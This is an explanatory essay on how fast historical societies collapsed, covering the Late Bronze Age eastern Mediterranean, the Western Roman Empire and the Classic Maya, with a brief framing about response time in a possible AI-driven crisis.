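# How Fast Societies Collapse, and How the Pace of an AI Transition Affects the Time to Respond

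## What collapse means and how its speed is measured

Societal collapse is a large and lasting loss of political, economic or social organisation that happens quickly relative to the time the society took to build that organisation. Historians and archaeologists have applied the word to the end of the Western Roman Empire, the emptying of the Classic Maya cities and the break-up of the Soviet Union. If advanced AI set off a crisis in the economy or the state, governments might have years to act, or only days. The time available would depend partly on the technology, including the disputed speed of takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. The rest would depend on how quickly institutions fail under strain and how quickly they respond. There is a historical record of both, but it is hard to interpret because scholars disagree about what counts as a collapse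 and often cannot say when one began.

### Definitions that have speed built in

Most writers start from Joseph Tainter's *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), which defines collapse as a political process in which a society rapidly loses much of an established level of sociopolitical complexity. Two of Tainter's conditions, quoted in Guy Middleton's *Introducing Collapse* (2017), concern time. The society must have been at its level of complexity, or developing toward it, for more than one or two generations, so Tainter excludes the Carolingian Empire as a failed attempt at empire building. The loss must also take "no more than a few decades". Tainter counts anything slower or milder as weakness and decline.

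Complexity in this sense consists of fairly observable features. Roman (2023), in *Theories and Models*, lists social ranks, specialised occupations, central control, rule of law, monuments, trade, the flow of information and a single political unit that holds a territory together. When most of these disappear or shrink sharply, a society is collapsing in Tainter's sense.

The ecologists Graeme Cumming and Garry Peterson (2017), in *Unifying Research on Social–Ecological Resilience and Collapse*, proposed a stricter test with four conditions. A system must lose its identity, meaning the key actors, parts and relationships that made it that system. It must do so quickly compared with the time those parts take to renew themselves. The loss of people, wealth or other capital must be substantial, and the consequences must outlast a generation, or at least last much longer than the system's usual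 fluctuations. For human societies, they defined "fast" as under 25 years, about one generation, because people may experience anything slower as gradual decline.

Their own examples fit this badly. To illustrate a substantial loss, they cite Detroit, whose population fell by about 60 per cent in 60 years, and the lowland Maya of Guatemala, whose population fell by over 90 per cent in roughly a century. They present both as events that other people have labelled collapses, but the 17 cases from which they derive their mechanisms of collapse also include the Maya, as well as the Western Roman Empire, for which the data run from about 200 to 476 CE.

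If a historian finds that every case meeting Tainter's definition ran its course within a few decades, she has learned nothing about how fast societies collapse, because the definition excludes slow cases. A relative standard, such as "fast compared with the time it took to build", has a milder form of the same problem. Historians can avoid this circularity by selecting cases for the size and permanence of the loss, then timing them and keeping the slow ones in the sample. Most of the slow cases are declines, meaning losses of the same kind that are slower or smaller, so that institutions keep working while they shrink. Some bias will remain, because sudden and dramatic endings are the ones that become famous.

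### The case against the word

Some historians and archaeologists think the word "collapse" is misleading. Haldon, Chase and colleagues (2020), in *Demystifying Collapse*, argue that it often only dramatises distant events and compresses many lifetimes into a few sentences. Their strongest comparison is with the Ottoman and Spanish empires, which left good records and lost their power over two to three centuries as new technologies, new rivals and a changing world economy weakened them. Historians do not usually call either process a collapse, in part because the documents show how long and uneven it was. If only ruins and pollen samples had survived, some researchers would probably have proposed a catastrophe.

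Middleton, a co-author of that article, finds the same compression in the press. In 2012 *The Times of India* reported that climate had killed Harappan civilisation, the Bronze Age urban culture of the Indus basin. The research paper behind the headline described shrinking settlements, abandoned sites and an eastward shift of settlement, but no sudden ending.

Scholars have also reassessed the end of Egypt's Old Kingdom, the state that built the great pyramids. Older accounts say it fell into civil war, famine and anarchy around 2200 BCE. *Collapse? What Collapse?*, a report in *Science* on a meeting of scholars in Cambridge, quotes the Egyptologist Miroslav Barta as saying "there was no collapse." He says the unified state disappeared and the building of large monuments stopped, but copper still arrived from abroad and a form of kingship continued locally. He adds that the peasants may never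 have noticed, though this is conjecture, since they left no diaries. John Baines of Oxford says Barta's view that the transition was gradual is more or less the consensus.

The archaeologist Harvey Weiss, who blames drought for several ancient collapses, disagrees with the sceptics, saying in the same report that "it's hard to eat when there is no food". Sharratt (2023), who reviews research on the aftermath of collapse in the Americas, agrees that the evidence contradicts stories of apocalypse and disappearance, but warns that too much stress on continuity hides how varied and unsettled those periods were. The field as a whole has still moved toward the sceptics. Middleton (2024), in *Collapse Studies in Archaeology from 2012 to 2023*, finds that apocalyptic narratives have become less acceptable.

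The sceptics also build speed into their definition of collapse. Haldon and colleagues adopt a version of the Cumming and Peterson conditions, require change within "years and decades rather than centuries", and suggest the word "transformation" for anything much slower. A conclusion that true collapse is rare would therefore follow partly from the definition, just as Tainter's definition guarantees that collapse is fast.

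Haldon and colleagues also draw on research into how people react to traumatic events, and conclude that most people cannot recognise a collapse while they are living through it. If that is right, a slow change does not guarantee time to act, because a government can spend decades in trouble without knowing what kind of trouble it is in.

### Three clocks

Much of this disagreement is about what collapsed. Middleton follows the archaeologists Norman Yoffee and George Cowgill in distinguishing state, society and civilisation. For example, the political system of the western Roman Empire collapsed in the fifth century, but Roman civilisation survived in altered form. For crises, where the concern is who can still act and who gets hurt, it is more useful to distinguish the end of a government, the fall of an economy and the breakdown of daily order.

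A government ends when officials, soldiers and taxpayers stop obeying it. An economy's fall can be seen in its output, trade and income per head. Daily order has broken down when ordinary people can no longer count on getting food or going out safely. These three kinds of collapse can start at different times and move at different speeds.

Cumming and Peterson's cases include a group of low-income countries, among them Cameroon, Ethiopia and Zambia, where income per head fell for prolonged periods between the 1960s and the 1990s. State collapse and the loss of civil peace often accompany such falls, but not always; an economy can also fail because its government pursues harmful policies for years, or because trading partners impose sanctions. Haldon and colleagues describe a different kind of case, in which the eastern Roman Empire lost a large part of its territory, and revenue with it,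 in the seventh century, but the administration in Constantinople went on raising and distributing the revenue that remained. The historian John Hatcher told the Cambridge meeting that the Black Death ravaged Europe in the fourteenth century without overturning its social order.

Combining the date of one kind of collapse with the effects of another gives a false speed. For example, if an economy began to decline ten years before the government fell, attributing the hardship of that decline to the day the government fell makes it look like a sudden catastrophe.

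Each clock also has a slow part and a fast part. The build-up is the period in which a society becomes more fragile while its institutions still function, and the fast phase is the period in which most of the loss of function happens. Barta dates the first important changes in Old Kingdom Egypt to the 25th century BCE, when kings built smaller pyramids and power had begun to move toward the regions. Start timing there and the end of the Old Kingdom took over two centuries. Start with the disappearance of the unified state and it took far less, though nobody can say exactly how much. Scholars who argue over whether such a collapse was fast or slow are sometimes timing different stretches of the same history. (How long states last before they get into trouble is another statistic again.)

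### When a response can work

The length of a crisis does not settle whether anyone can stop it. Three further terms are needed for that:

- **Point of no return:** the moment after which the means available can no longer prevent or reverse the loss.
- **Response window:** the time between the first reliable warning and the point of no return.
- **Response time:** the time institutions need to detect a problem, decide what to do and put it into effect.

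A response succeeds only if the window, *W*, is longer than the response time, *R* (*W* > *R*). The response time is the total number of days spent on detection, decision and execution.

In a hypothetical example, an island state imports all its fuel. On day 0, a customs office correctly reports that shipments have stopped. Without new fuel, the tanks will run dry on day 30, the water pumps will fail, and the population will leave permanently. The energy ministry needs 6 days to understand what the report means, the cabinet needs another 9 to agree on an emergency purchase, and delivery takes 12. The response time is therefore 27 days and the window is 30, so the fuel arrives three days before the tanks run dry. Because delivery takes 12 days, the cabinet has to place the order by day 18.

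If the customs report came five days later and nothing else changed, the window would shrink to 25 days and the same government would fail, even though the crisis moved no faster. If parliament had authorised emergency purchases in advance, the decision would take 1 day instead of 9, the response time would drop to 19 days, and the island would survive even with the late warning. The fuel stocks might have been falling for ten years before day 0, but those years would not lengthen the window if nobody was measuring the tanks.

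It is uncertain how early a reliable warning can come. Researchers have developed statistical indicators that a system is losing resilience, such as changes in how much it fluctuates. But Cumming and Peterson caution that observers may not detect these signals while collapse is still avoidable, and that some kinds of collapse are fundamentally unpredictable. If the first reliable warning arrives after the point of no return, institutions cannot prevent the collapse, however quickly they respond.

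The rule states only a necessary condition, because a society with enough time must still choose the right response. Haldon and colleagues describe medieval Gaelic Ireland, where severe weather repeatedly killed large numbers of cattle. Farmers in neighbouring Britain stored winter fodder. The Gaelic Irish had time to adopt the practice and almost certainly knew of it, but made little visible effort to do so. Their leaders responded to bad weather with mass gatherings, penance and appeals to God. It is unclear whether these rituals displaced the practical remedy, and Irish farmers may simply have accepted the risk because winters were usually mild.

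### What coarse dates do to speed

Measuring all these intervals requires dates, and for ancient societies the dates are often too imprecise. Radiocarbon dating measures how much of a radioactive form of carbon remains in once-living material, and a calibration curve converts the result into a range of probable calendar years, often decades wide.

Suppose people abandoned three towns in the years 100, 130 and 160, and each date has an error of 40 years either way. The ranges are 60 to 140, 90 to 170 and 120 to 200. All three include the years 120 to 140, so the evidence is consistent with people leaving every town in a single season, even though the abandonments spanned sixty years. Conversely, if everyone had left in the same year, the measured dates could still scatter over several decades and look like a slow decline.

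Both mistakes occur in practice. Tankersley and colleagues claimed that a cosmic airburst, an object from space exploding in the atmosphere, ended the Hopewell culture of eastern North America. *Refuting the sensational claim of a Hopewell-ending cosmic airburst* argues that their dating model, published without its code, does not support a single event, and that their soil profiles show no sign of the burned living surfaces their claim requires. *Radiocarbon, Bayesian chronological modeling and early European metal circulation*, a study of sites in the Mohawk River valley, describes the opposite problem. The calibration curve flattens and reverses between about 1500 and 1600, which spreads out the probable dates, and a first model of the sites gave some of them implausibly long periods of occupation.

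Archaeologists often add up the probability ranges of many dates to get a curve of activity over time, which makes abrupt changes look gradual. For Neolithic villages in Alsace, *The Cultural Project* replaced such curves with more precise estimates and found that people could have perceived most of the changes within a lifetime. Comparing two kinds of record is even riskier. According to *The abrupt climate change near 4,400 yr BP on the cultural transition*, mismatched chronologies can create an apparent lag of up to 300 years between a change in climate and the response of vegetation. If we treat a drought as the warning and a city's abandonment as the end, the apparent time to respond could likewise come from mismatched dates.

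Statistical models can narrow these ranges by combining radiocarbon results with coins, written sources, tree rings and what archaeologists already believe about a site, as Historic England's *Bayesian Chronological Modelling* explains. The improvement depends on those beliefs being sound. In the Mohawk case, the first model was wrong because it lacked additional constraints. But when a constraint concerns how long people stayed at a site, the model's estimate of duration already includes an assumption about duration.

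The dating evidence for some societies may never be precise enough to show how fast they collapsed. The Hohokam, who built large irrigation systems around what is now Phoenix, Arizona, disappear from the record after about 1450 CE. The archaeologist Randall McGuire told *Science* that this was a slow process over 150 years or more. His colleague Paul Fish agreed that no simple cause explains it, but doubted that the dating evidence can show how rapid the decline was. Radiocarbon dating can give the same range for a government that fell in three weeks and one that crumbled over thirty years. Ancient cases can therefore provide some evidence about build-ups that lasted a century, but almost none about fast phases that lasted days. Evidence about fast phases has to come from societies that kept dated records.

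## The eastern Mediterranean around 1200 BCE

Between about 1250 and 1100 BCE, several kingdoms of the eastern Mediterranean disappeared, and the long-distance trade between the kingdoms broke up into smaller networks. Historians call this the Late Bronze Age collapse. The kingdoms depended on one another, so the failure of one may have hastened the failure of the next. They left archives of letters, but the letters rarely carry a date.

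### What the kingdoms needed from one another

The Hittite Empire ruled most of Anatolia, in modern Turkey, and part of Syria from its capital, Hattusa. Egypt was its great rival. Ugarit, a port on the Syrian coast, owed allegiance to the Hittite king, and Cyprus exported copper. In Greece, local kings governed from palaces such as Mycenae and Pylos, and archaeologists call their culture Mycenaean. *Crisis in Context* (Knapp and Manning, 2016) puts the period of prosperous contact across the region at nearly 300 years.

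Bronze is an alloy of copper and tin, and tin came from as far away as Afghanistan. Letters from Mari, in Mesopotamia, describe tin travelling through Ugarit to Crete as early as the eighteenth century BCE. A king who wanted bronze weapons therefore relied on merchants and ports he did not control. Rulers also traded directly with each other and called the goods gifts. In the fourteenth century BCE the kings of Egypt, Assyria and Babylonia exchanged copper and gold, and foreign princesses married pharaohs.

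The members depended on the network in different ways. Coastal cities could ask for grain by sea. The Hittite heartland lay inland. In *Severe multi-year drought coincident with Hittite collapse around 1198–1196 bc*, Manning, Kocik and colleagues (2023) argue that caravans could not have carried grain there in bulk, so its people had to live on their own harvests. Mycenaean kings seem to have rewarded their followers with imported luxuries, so a break in trade could weaken a king even while his farmers had enough to eat.

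### Warnings without dates

Much of what historians know about Ugarit's last years comes from the archive of a merchant named Urtenu. In 2016, French scholars published translations of 130 tablets from his house, according to *Archaeology* magazine. In one letter, an official begs the king for grain and warns that his household will starve. In another, the king of Ugarit asks the pharaoh for grain to save his citizens. The archive also includes an urgent request for military support against enemies approaching the city. If scholars could date these letters, they could estimate how long Ugarit had to respond. Without dates, the last plea may have been sent weeks or years before the attack.

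The archaeologist Yoram Cohen told the magazine that the enemy came from the sea and destroyed the city "at one go". The attackers' identity is less clear. Egyptian inscriptions describe attacks by groups whom modern scholars call the Sea Peoples, but some of these groups appear in Ugarit's letters in a peaceful context.

Reports of hunger were a poor predictor of collapse. Nine texts mention famine or grain shortage in Hittite lands. Manning and colleagues place only two of them at the end of the thirteenth century BCE, and the other seven are earlier or undated. An official who treated every such report as a sign of collapse would probably have raised several false alarms.

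The best estimates for the main events are these:

| Event | Date (BCE) | How firm the date is |
|---|---|---|
| The Hittite court leaves Hattusa | Around or shortly after 1200 | No exact year; the last known king took the throne about 1207 |
| Attackers destroy Ugarit | About 1185 | An estimate from several kinds of evidence |
| The Mycenaean palaces fall | About 1200 and the decades after | No exact year for any palace |
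| Ramesses III of Egypt fights the Sea Peoples | 1188 or 1177 | Depends on the choice of Egyptian chronology |
| Assassins kill Ramesses III, and Egypt's long decline follows | About 1155 | Approximate |

Excavations indicate that the royal administration had already emptied Hattusa before it burned, so the fire does not show when the government ended. Ramesses III's inscription lists the Hittites among those the Sea Peoples swept away before they reached Egypt. It also lists Carchemish, a city in northern Syria where a branch of the Hittite royal family went on ruling, so the pharaoh was probably exaggerating the power of an enemy he claimed to have beaten.

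Radiocarbon dating does not settle the order either. David Kaniewski and colleagues dated the destruction of Tell Tweini, 40 km south of Ugarit, to between 1194 and 1190 BCE. Knapp and Manning reanalysed the same samples with a model that allows for material older than the destruction, and found a most likely range of 1182 to 1111 BCE.

### Three dry years in Anatolia

Until recently the climate evidence was just as imprecise. Manning and colleagues improved it with juniper timbers from Gordion, about 230 km west of Hattusa. A juniper adds one ring a year, and the ring is narrow when spring and summer are dry. Researchers had already matched ring patterns between overlapping timbers to build a sequence from about 1775 to 748 BCE, accurate to within about three years. Twenty-three samples, from about 18 trees, include the year 1200. The team removed the effect of age on growth in six ways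 and got similar results each time.

No junipers survive near Gordion for comparison, so the team could not convert ring width into millimetres of rain and used frequencies instead. At the nearest weather station, 6.25 per cent of the years from 1929 to 2009 had less than 250 mm of rain, roughly the minimum for growing cereals. The team therefore treated the years with the lowest 6.25 per cent of ring values as probable years of serious harvest failure. Between about 1270 and 1135 BCE, such years occurred consecutively only once, in 1198, 1197 and 1196. At least half of the 12 years from 1198 to 1187 were in the driest fifth of the record.

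Carbon isotopes gave a second test. A tree short of water closes the pores in its leaves, and the wood it then forms contains a larger share of carbon-13, a heavier form of carbon. The carbon-13 values in four of the Gordion trees indicate dry to very dry conditions from about 1232 to 1192, with a peak around 1195.

Farmers in the region planned for one bad year. A second failed harvest would have emptied their grain stores. By the third, the archaeologist Eric Cline notes in *Tree Rings, Drought, and the Collapse of the Hittite Empire* (2023), people might have been eating the seed for the next planting. The state also taxed grain, so its income would have shrunk just as its subjects needed help. John Marston, an environmental archaeologist outside the team, says in *Tree rings hint at the fall of the Hittite Empire* (Basilio, 2023) that people had little reason to trust a state that could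 not provide that help.

This would have left very little time to respond. The first dry year looked like any other, so a reliable warning could hardly have come before the second harvest failed. By then the government had perhaps a year, and no practical way to bring in enough grain. Müge Durusu-Tanrıöver, another outside archaeologist, suggested in a comment quoted by AFP (2023) that the drought might have tipped the empire past its "point of no return".

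The link between the drought and the empire's fall is still an inference. Nobody knows what year the court left Hattusa, and an alternative dating scheme would date the tree rings about three years later, so the court could have left before the worst of the drought. A photo caption in Metcalfe (2023), *3,200-year-old trees reveal the collapse of an ancient empire*, has the Hittites "disappearing" around 1198 BCE, but that is the date of the drought. Manning and colleagues say they lack the evidence to establish direct causation.

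The same rings show an earlier run of three years in the driest category, from 1494 to 1492 BCE. The Hittite kingdom lasted almost three more centuries, so three such years were not always enough to destroy it. If the later drought did destroy it, something else had made the state more fragile or its enemies stronger.

### Did one failure cause the next?

Cline thinks drought was probably the main cause of many of the region's troubles. He also lists famine, migration, earthquakes, invasion, rebellion and possibly disease, and argues that they did the most damage if they struck in quick succession. The result would be a cascade, in which each failure makes the next more likely.

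In such a chain, the loss of a port like Ugarit would deprive its trading partners of tin and grain. Some of its unemployed sailors and soldiers might turn to piracy, which would make the remaining sea routes less safe. Neighbouring kings would then collect less revenue and have less to spend on defence. Each step is plausible, and economists have described similar contagion between banks. The publisher's summary of Cline's *1177 B.C.* (2016) describes kingdoms falling "like dominoes" within a few decades.

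Knapp and Manning doubt that the evidence can support so neat a sequence. They describe changes that happened at different times over nearly a century and a half, and insist that even if climate played a part, the immediate causes of the destructions were mainly human. They call the exact dates in Cline's book best guesses, resting on a few radiocarbon results, some fixed points in written sources and circular reasoning. (Cline does not claim much precision for his title: Brewminate quotes him treating 1177 as a convenient marker, like 476 CE for the end of the western Roman Empire.)

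Knapp and Manning mainly criticize the climate research. In *Environmental Roots of the Late Bronze Age Crisis* (2013), Kaniewski and colleagues used a sediment core from Cyprus to argue that the crisis, the sea raids and the start of a 300-year drought were one event. Knapp and Manning point out that only three radiocarbon dates anchor the core, and that the key period after 1300 BCE has no useful dating. An earlier core from Syria is better dated, but even the narrower of two estimates places its sample for the start of the drought anywhere between 1278 and 1160 BCE. The drought could therefore have started before or after the destructions.

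Sturt Manning co-wrote both this critique and, seven years later, the tree-ring study that supplied the yearly record the critique had found missing, though only for central Anatolia. Later droughts suggest that most of the Hittite lands would have had drought at the same time while other parts of the Mediterranean had different weather, so the Gordion rings cannot explain what happened in Greece.

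Cline's case is therefore strongest for particular links. Ugarit was a Hittite dependency, and losing its protector would have left it more exposed. But to show a cascade across the whole region, archaeologists would need to know the order of the failures, and for most sites they do not. Knapp and Manning's caution is justified on that point, though imprecise dates are not evidence that the failures were independent.

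### Unequal survivors

Cline's *After 1177 B.C.* (2024) traces eight societies through the centuries that followed. In an excerpt from its conclusions, *Resilience and Rebirth* (2024), he argues that the Hittites and the Mycenaeans did collapse, because their political systems ended completely. He also objects to scholars who speak only of "transformation", since the word can hide how much people suffered.

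Elsewhere the results were very different. According to Science News' review *‘After 1177 B.C.’ describes how societies fared when the Bronze Age ended*, the Phoenicians, Canaanites living in coastal cities in what is now Lebanon, took over sea routes after rival ports fell. On Cyprus, people founded new towns as silt filled the old harbours, and metalworkers helped start a regional iron industry. Assyria and Babylonia kept their social systems but needed centuries to regain their former power. Egypt repelled the Sea Peoples and kept its pharaohs, but lost standing in international trade. *After 1177 BC* (Griffiths, 2024) describes 200 years of low Nile floods and drought after the assassination of Ramesses III. In Greece, writing disappeared along with the palaces, and the survivors rebuilt slowly.

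Cline sorts these outcomes using a distinction from disaster research. In Big Think's *The collapse that accidentally built the modern world*, he explains that a society that copes is trying to get through to tomorrow, one that adapts is planning for the next weeks or months, and one that transforms changes itself so that the disaster cannot happen again. The scheme describes the survivors well but explains their survival less well, because historians call the Phoenicians resilient on the grounds that they prospered. Cline also admits that his practical advice, such as keeping backup systems for food and trade, is common sense that others would offer without studying the Bronze Age.

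### A city in days, a region in decades

An attack from the sea could destroy a city like Ugarit in days, though no surviving text records how long the assault took. The evidence gives only an upper limit for how long the Hittite government took to collapse. Its last known king came to the throne about 1207 BCE and claimed victories at sea during his reign. Ramesses III listed the empire among the fallen in 1188 or 1177. If he was right at least about that, central rule ended within 20 to 30 years of the king's accession. The Mycenaean palace system probably collapsed within about a generation, though people may have continued to live in the lower town at Tiryns for decades afterwards.

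Estimates of how long the collapse took across the whole region range from a few decades to Knapp and Manning's century and a half. The longer estimate includes every local change from the mid-thirteenth century to the end of the twelfth, so the estimates partly measure different things. By either estimate, the regional network broke down far more slowly than its individual cities fell. Trade took about four centuries to return to its old scale.

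The slower regional pace gave some governments time to act. Egypt had recorded an attack by Sea Peoples about 30 years before Ramesses III fought them. Early in the dry period, its officials in Canaan were breeding hardier cattle and extending grain farming into drier land, although they could not have known how long the drought would last. Nothing in the surviving texts suggests that any court understood that the whole network was failing. Egypt's farming measures needed years to take effect, while Ugarit needed troops at once because enemies were approaching.

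## The Western Roman Empire and the Classic Maya

The Western Roman Empire lost its provinces over about seventy years, between 406 and 476 CE. The Maya kingdoms of the southern lowlands, in what are now Guatemala, Belize and southern Mexico, ended between about 760 and 910. Both are standard examples of slow collapse. They are better dated than the fall of the Hittites because Roman laws include the day they were issued and Maya kings recorded exact days on stone monuments. The dates show that parts of each society broke down within a few years while neighbouring parts carried on for decades or even grew.

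### How the western army shrank

Taxes on farmland paid for most of the Roman state, and the army was its largest expense. When invaders occupied or plundered a province, the government lost money it needed for soldiers. A smaller army could protect less land, so more provinces fell and revenue dropped again.

The army's budget could shrink faster than revenue if the court's costs stayed the same. In a hypothetical empire of ten provinces, each province pays 10 units of tax, the court and its officials cost 20, and the army gets the remaining 80. If three provinces fall, revenue drops to 70 and the army gets 50. Revenue has then fallen by 30 per cent and the army's budget by 37.5 per cent.

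The losses began at the end of 406 (some historians prefer 405), when Vandals, Alans and Suebi crossed the Rhine into Gaul. By 409 they were in Spain, and Britain was leaving Roman control. The Goths under Alaric marched through Italy and sacked Rome in 410. Even land the emperor kept yielded less tax after an army had crossed it. According to the Theodosian Code, a collection of imperial laws, the government cut taxes across much of central and southern Italy to a fifth of the normal rate in 413, and cut those of Campania, around Naples, to a ninth in 418.

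The historian Peter Heather estimates from the *Notitia Dignitatum*, a late Roman list of offices and army units, that nearly half the regiments in the western field army of 395 had disappeared by about 420. The government filled many of the gaps by promoting frontier garrisons to the field army, which made it look almost complete on paper but left the frontiers without those defenders.

The most damaging loss came in 439, when the Vandals took Carthage and with it the richest part of Roman North Africa, which had supplied taxes and grain. About five years later, the emperor Valentinian III introduced a sales tax, admitting in the law that current revenue could not feed and clothe his existing soldiers, let alone new recruits. By 476 the western court ruled little beyond Italy, and its troops, mostly recruited from outside the empire, wanted land there. Their commander Odoacer deposed the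 last emperor in Italy, Romulus Augustulus.

A state could survive a large loss of revenue. Between 633 and 641, the eastern empire lost perhaps two-thirds of its territory and up to three-quarters of its revenue to Arab armies, but it survived for another eight centuries. Haldon and colleagues credit its working tax administration, the mountains and harsh climate of Anatolia, which hindered invaders, and weather that happened to favour grain and livestock. A shared Christian ideology supported the emperor, and the provincial elite increasingly owed its rank to his court. The smaller territory was also cheaper to run.

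Western emperors had a weaker hold on their landowners. A landowner in southern Gaul could often keep much of his estate by coming to terms with the local Gothic king, so he had less reason to pay for the emperor's wars.

### Britain within a generation or two

Coins reached Britain mainly as pay for soldiers and officials. In 407 a general named Constantine took troops from Britain to Gaul to claim the imperial throne. According to the Greek historian Zosimus, the Britons expelled their Roman officials about two years later. Nobody later resumed sending coins to Britain to pay soldiers and officials.

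Bryan Ward-Perkins, in *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization* (2005), treats Britain as the most extreme case of economic decline in the former empire. Archaeologists can compare it with Italy through three ordinary signs of a specialised economy:

| | Britain | Italy |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | No regular supply after about 402; out of everyday use by about 430 | Minting continued under the new kings, with less small change |
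| Mass-produced pottery | Large potteries closed within roughly 20 to 50 years of 400 | Tableware from Africa kept arriving, in shrinking amounts, into the seventh century |
| Mortared stone and brick | New building stopped in the early fifth century and resumed with churches about 600 | Building continued on a smaller scale, mostly churches |

The range for British pottery is wide because archaeologists date late Roman layers largely by the coins in them. Almost no new coins appear after 402, so a pot made in 430 can look thirty years older than it is. Some potteries may have kept working for decades after new coins stopped appearing. Some towns and villas were also already shrinking before 400. Even allowing generously for both the dating problem and the earlier decline, Britain lost all three within about fifty years, and probably much of the loss came in the first twenty.

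They disappeared together because they depended on one another. A large pottery needed safe roads, towns to sell in and customers with coins, and all of these depended partly on the army's pay. Ward-Perkins adds that specialisation made the fall worse, because farmers who had bought good pots from a distant workshop for generations no longer had a skilled potter nearby. He concludes that the British economy fell below its level before the Roman conquest, when people in the south-east already used coins and wheel-made pottery.

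In Britain the government and the economy failed almost together. The end of the western government in 476 changed much less in Italy, where ordinary trade could have continued through that year. Odoacer and his successor Theodoric kept the Senate, the law courts and the tax offices. Much of the worst damage came after 535, when the eastern emperor Justinian sent armies to reconquer the peninsula and began nearly two decades of war.

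### Were ordinary people worse off?

Since Peter Brown's *The World of Late Antiquity* (1971), many historians have described these centuries as a transformation, in which Roman law, Christianity and city life continued in new forms. Haldon and colleagues describe daily life in the West in a similar way. Invaders sacked cities and massacred people, but they struck only a few population centres at a time, and most people carried on as before. The writers who described the sack of Rome as a tragedy belonged to a small elite. By the late fifth century most people in the West had never known the empire at full strength, and many saw their own world as a continuation of the old one under new rulers.

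Ward-Perkins's evidence largely avoids the problem of elite authors. In the Roman period even modest farmhouses had good pottery, and some had tiled roofs. Both then became rare across much of the West. Cattle bones show that livestock grew larger under Roman rule and became smaller again afterward. Farmers would have noticed that they could no longer buy decent cooking pots, even if they did not notice the loss of an emperor.

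Skeletal evidence, by contrast, suggests that health improved after Roman rule. Nikola Koepke and Joerg Baten found in *The Biological Standard of Living in Europe during the Last Two Millennia* (2005) that average heights in Europe stagnated under the Roman Empire and rose in the fifth and sixth centuries. In Britain, according to a survey by the archaeologists Charlotte Roberts and Margaret Cox, men averaged about 169 cm in the Roman period and about 172 cm in the early Middle Ages. Adult height depends partly on food and disease in childhood. Infections spread less in smaller towns, and farmers who paid less tax could eat more of what they grew.

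But the British figures include immigrants from northern Europe, who may have come from taller populations. A fall in population can also make the survivors' children taller by leaving more land for each person, even if the collapse itself benefited no one. The evidence that people lost material goods is therefore stronger than the evidence that collapse improved their health. The two findings are compatible, since people could have eaten better than their ancestors while living in worse housing.

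### The last dated monuments

Maya kings put up carved stones to record their reigns, and dated many of the stones in the Long Count, a calendar that counts days from a fixed starting point. The last such date in a city roughly marks when its royal government ended, but it is weak evidence of when the inhabitants left.

Ebert, Prufer and colleagues (2015), in *Terminal Long Count Dates and the Disintegration of Classic Period Maya Polities*, analysed 89 of these final dates. They found that the kingdoms contracted around seven core areas. The dates do not support earlier researchers' proposal that collapse spread from west to east. The end of royal monument carving can be followed separately in three regions, where it took from 24 years, about a generation, to 127 years.

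The monuments do not show a single wave of decline crossing the whole lowlands, which also weakens the popular picture of a chain reaction. National Geographic describes a decline that began in Petexbatún, a region of western Guatemala, and spread from city to city until they "fell like dominoes". War and refugees could well have spread trouble locally, from one kingdom to a neighbouring one.

The last dated monuments at three of the greatest cities are from 869 at Tikal, 884 at Caracol and 899 at Calakmul, according to Haldon and colleagues. Each dynasty may have lasted years longer, because kings often set up a monument to mark the close of a twenty-year calendar period and a dynasty could survive its last one by nearly two decades without leaving another. Monuments can also continue long after a city starts to decline, so they are a poor guide to when its troubles began. Calakmul went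 into decline in the early ninth century, most of a century before its last inscription, which National Geographic dates to 909, ten years later than Haldon and colleagues do.

Individual towns could end much faster. At Aguateca, a fortified royal centre in Petexbatún, the archaeologist Takeshi Inomata and his colleagues found tools and ornaments still on the floors of burned houses. Attackers apparently arrived about 810, and the residents fled or became captives. At nearby Ceibal, Inomata's team combined 154 radiocarbon dates with other finds. According to World Archaeology, they found smaller crises, linked to war and political conflict, followed by a rapid major collapse and a brief recovery. The same sequence had occurred there in the second century.

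The population took longer to fall. The lowlands had at least three million people between 600 and 750, and a newer estimate, based on laser surveys of the forest, is 7 to 11 million. An essay in Aeon describes a decline from 750 to 1050, with mortality 10 to 15 per cent above normal. If 40 of every 1,000 people died in a normal year, births matched those deaths, and nobody moved away, this would mean 4 to 6 extra deaths per 1,000 people each year. Villagers might hardly notice, but after a century the population would be 33 to 45 per cent smaller. Lower birth rates and migration could easily have accounted for the rest of the decline.

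Haldon and colleagues have doubts about the word "collapse", but they accept it for the southern Maya. The region had recovered within decades from an earlier abandonment, between about 150 and 200 CE. After the later collapse, the rains soon improved, but people did not return to the interior in large numbers.

### Drought in the north

The breakdown began during a period of dry weather. Braun, Breitenbach and colleagues (2023), in *Decline in seasonal predictability potentially destabilized Classic Maya societies*, used a cave record from Belize to show that severe drought struck between 700 and 800 and that the timing of the seasonal rains became harder to predict. The timing mattered because farmers had to clear and plant their fields before the rains began.

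A more detailed record comes from a stalagmite in north-west Yucatán. *Classic Maya response to multiyear seasonal droughts in Northwest Yucatán, Mexico* (James, Carolin and colleagues, 2025) uses it to reconstruct the wet seasons from 871 to 1021. The stalagmite added a layer about a millimetre thick each year. Rain in a dry year contains a larger share of oxygen-18, a heavier form of oxygen, and some of that difference remains in the stone. The team took about twelve samples from each layer, so they could separate the wet season from the dry one. They defined an extreme drought as at least three consecutive years in which the wet season was drier than average by more than one standard deviation (a measure of normal variation).

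They found eight such droughts. The longest lasted 13 years, from 929 to 942, while the longest in Yucatán's records from 1500 to 1900 lasted 10 years. Famines after droughts in the colonial period killed an estimated 20 to 50 per cent of the Indigenous Maya population, though colonial rule and new diseases make that an imperfect comparison with the Classic Maya.

Counting layers gives the length of each drought almost exactly, but the whole sequence could be up to six years too early or too late. That affects how the droughts line up with the inscriptions at Uxmal, the main city of the Puuc hills, which run only from 895 to 907. James and colleagues date three droughts to 893–897, 899–905 and 912–916, which puts the last inscription between the second and third. If the sequence were shifted a few years in either direction, that inscription would fall inside a drought. Uxmal's political system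 ended around 950, about eight years after the longest drought, but that date is also an estimate.

The stalagmite record cannot explain the fall of the southern cities, because it begins in 871, two years after Tikal's last dated monument and more than a century after the first signs of breakdown. It also comes from a drier region, and the team could not convert the oxygen values into amounts of rain.

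Rainfall alone doesn't easily explain why some northern cities grew while the wetter south emptied. The north-west gets 300 to 600 mm of rain a year, and the south-east gets 1,200 to 1,600 mm. But much of the southern interior stands high above the groundwater, so its cities relied on reservoirs, which needed rain and constant upkeep. Merchants were also moving to routes around the peninsula instead of across it, and the kingdoms of the interior were fighting one another.

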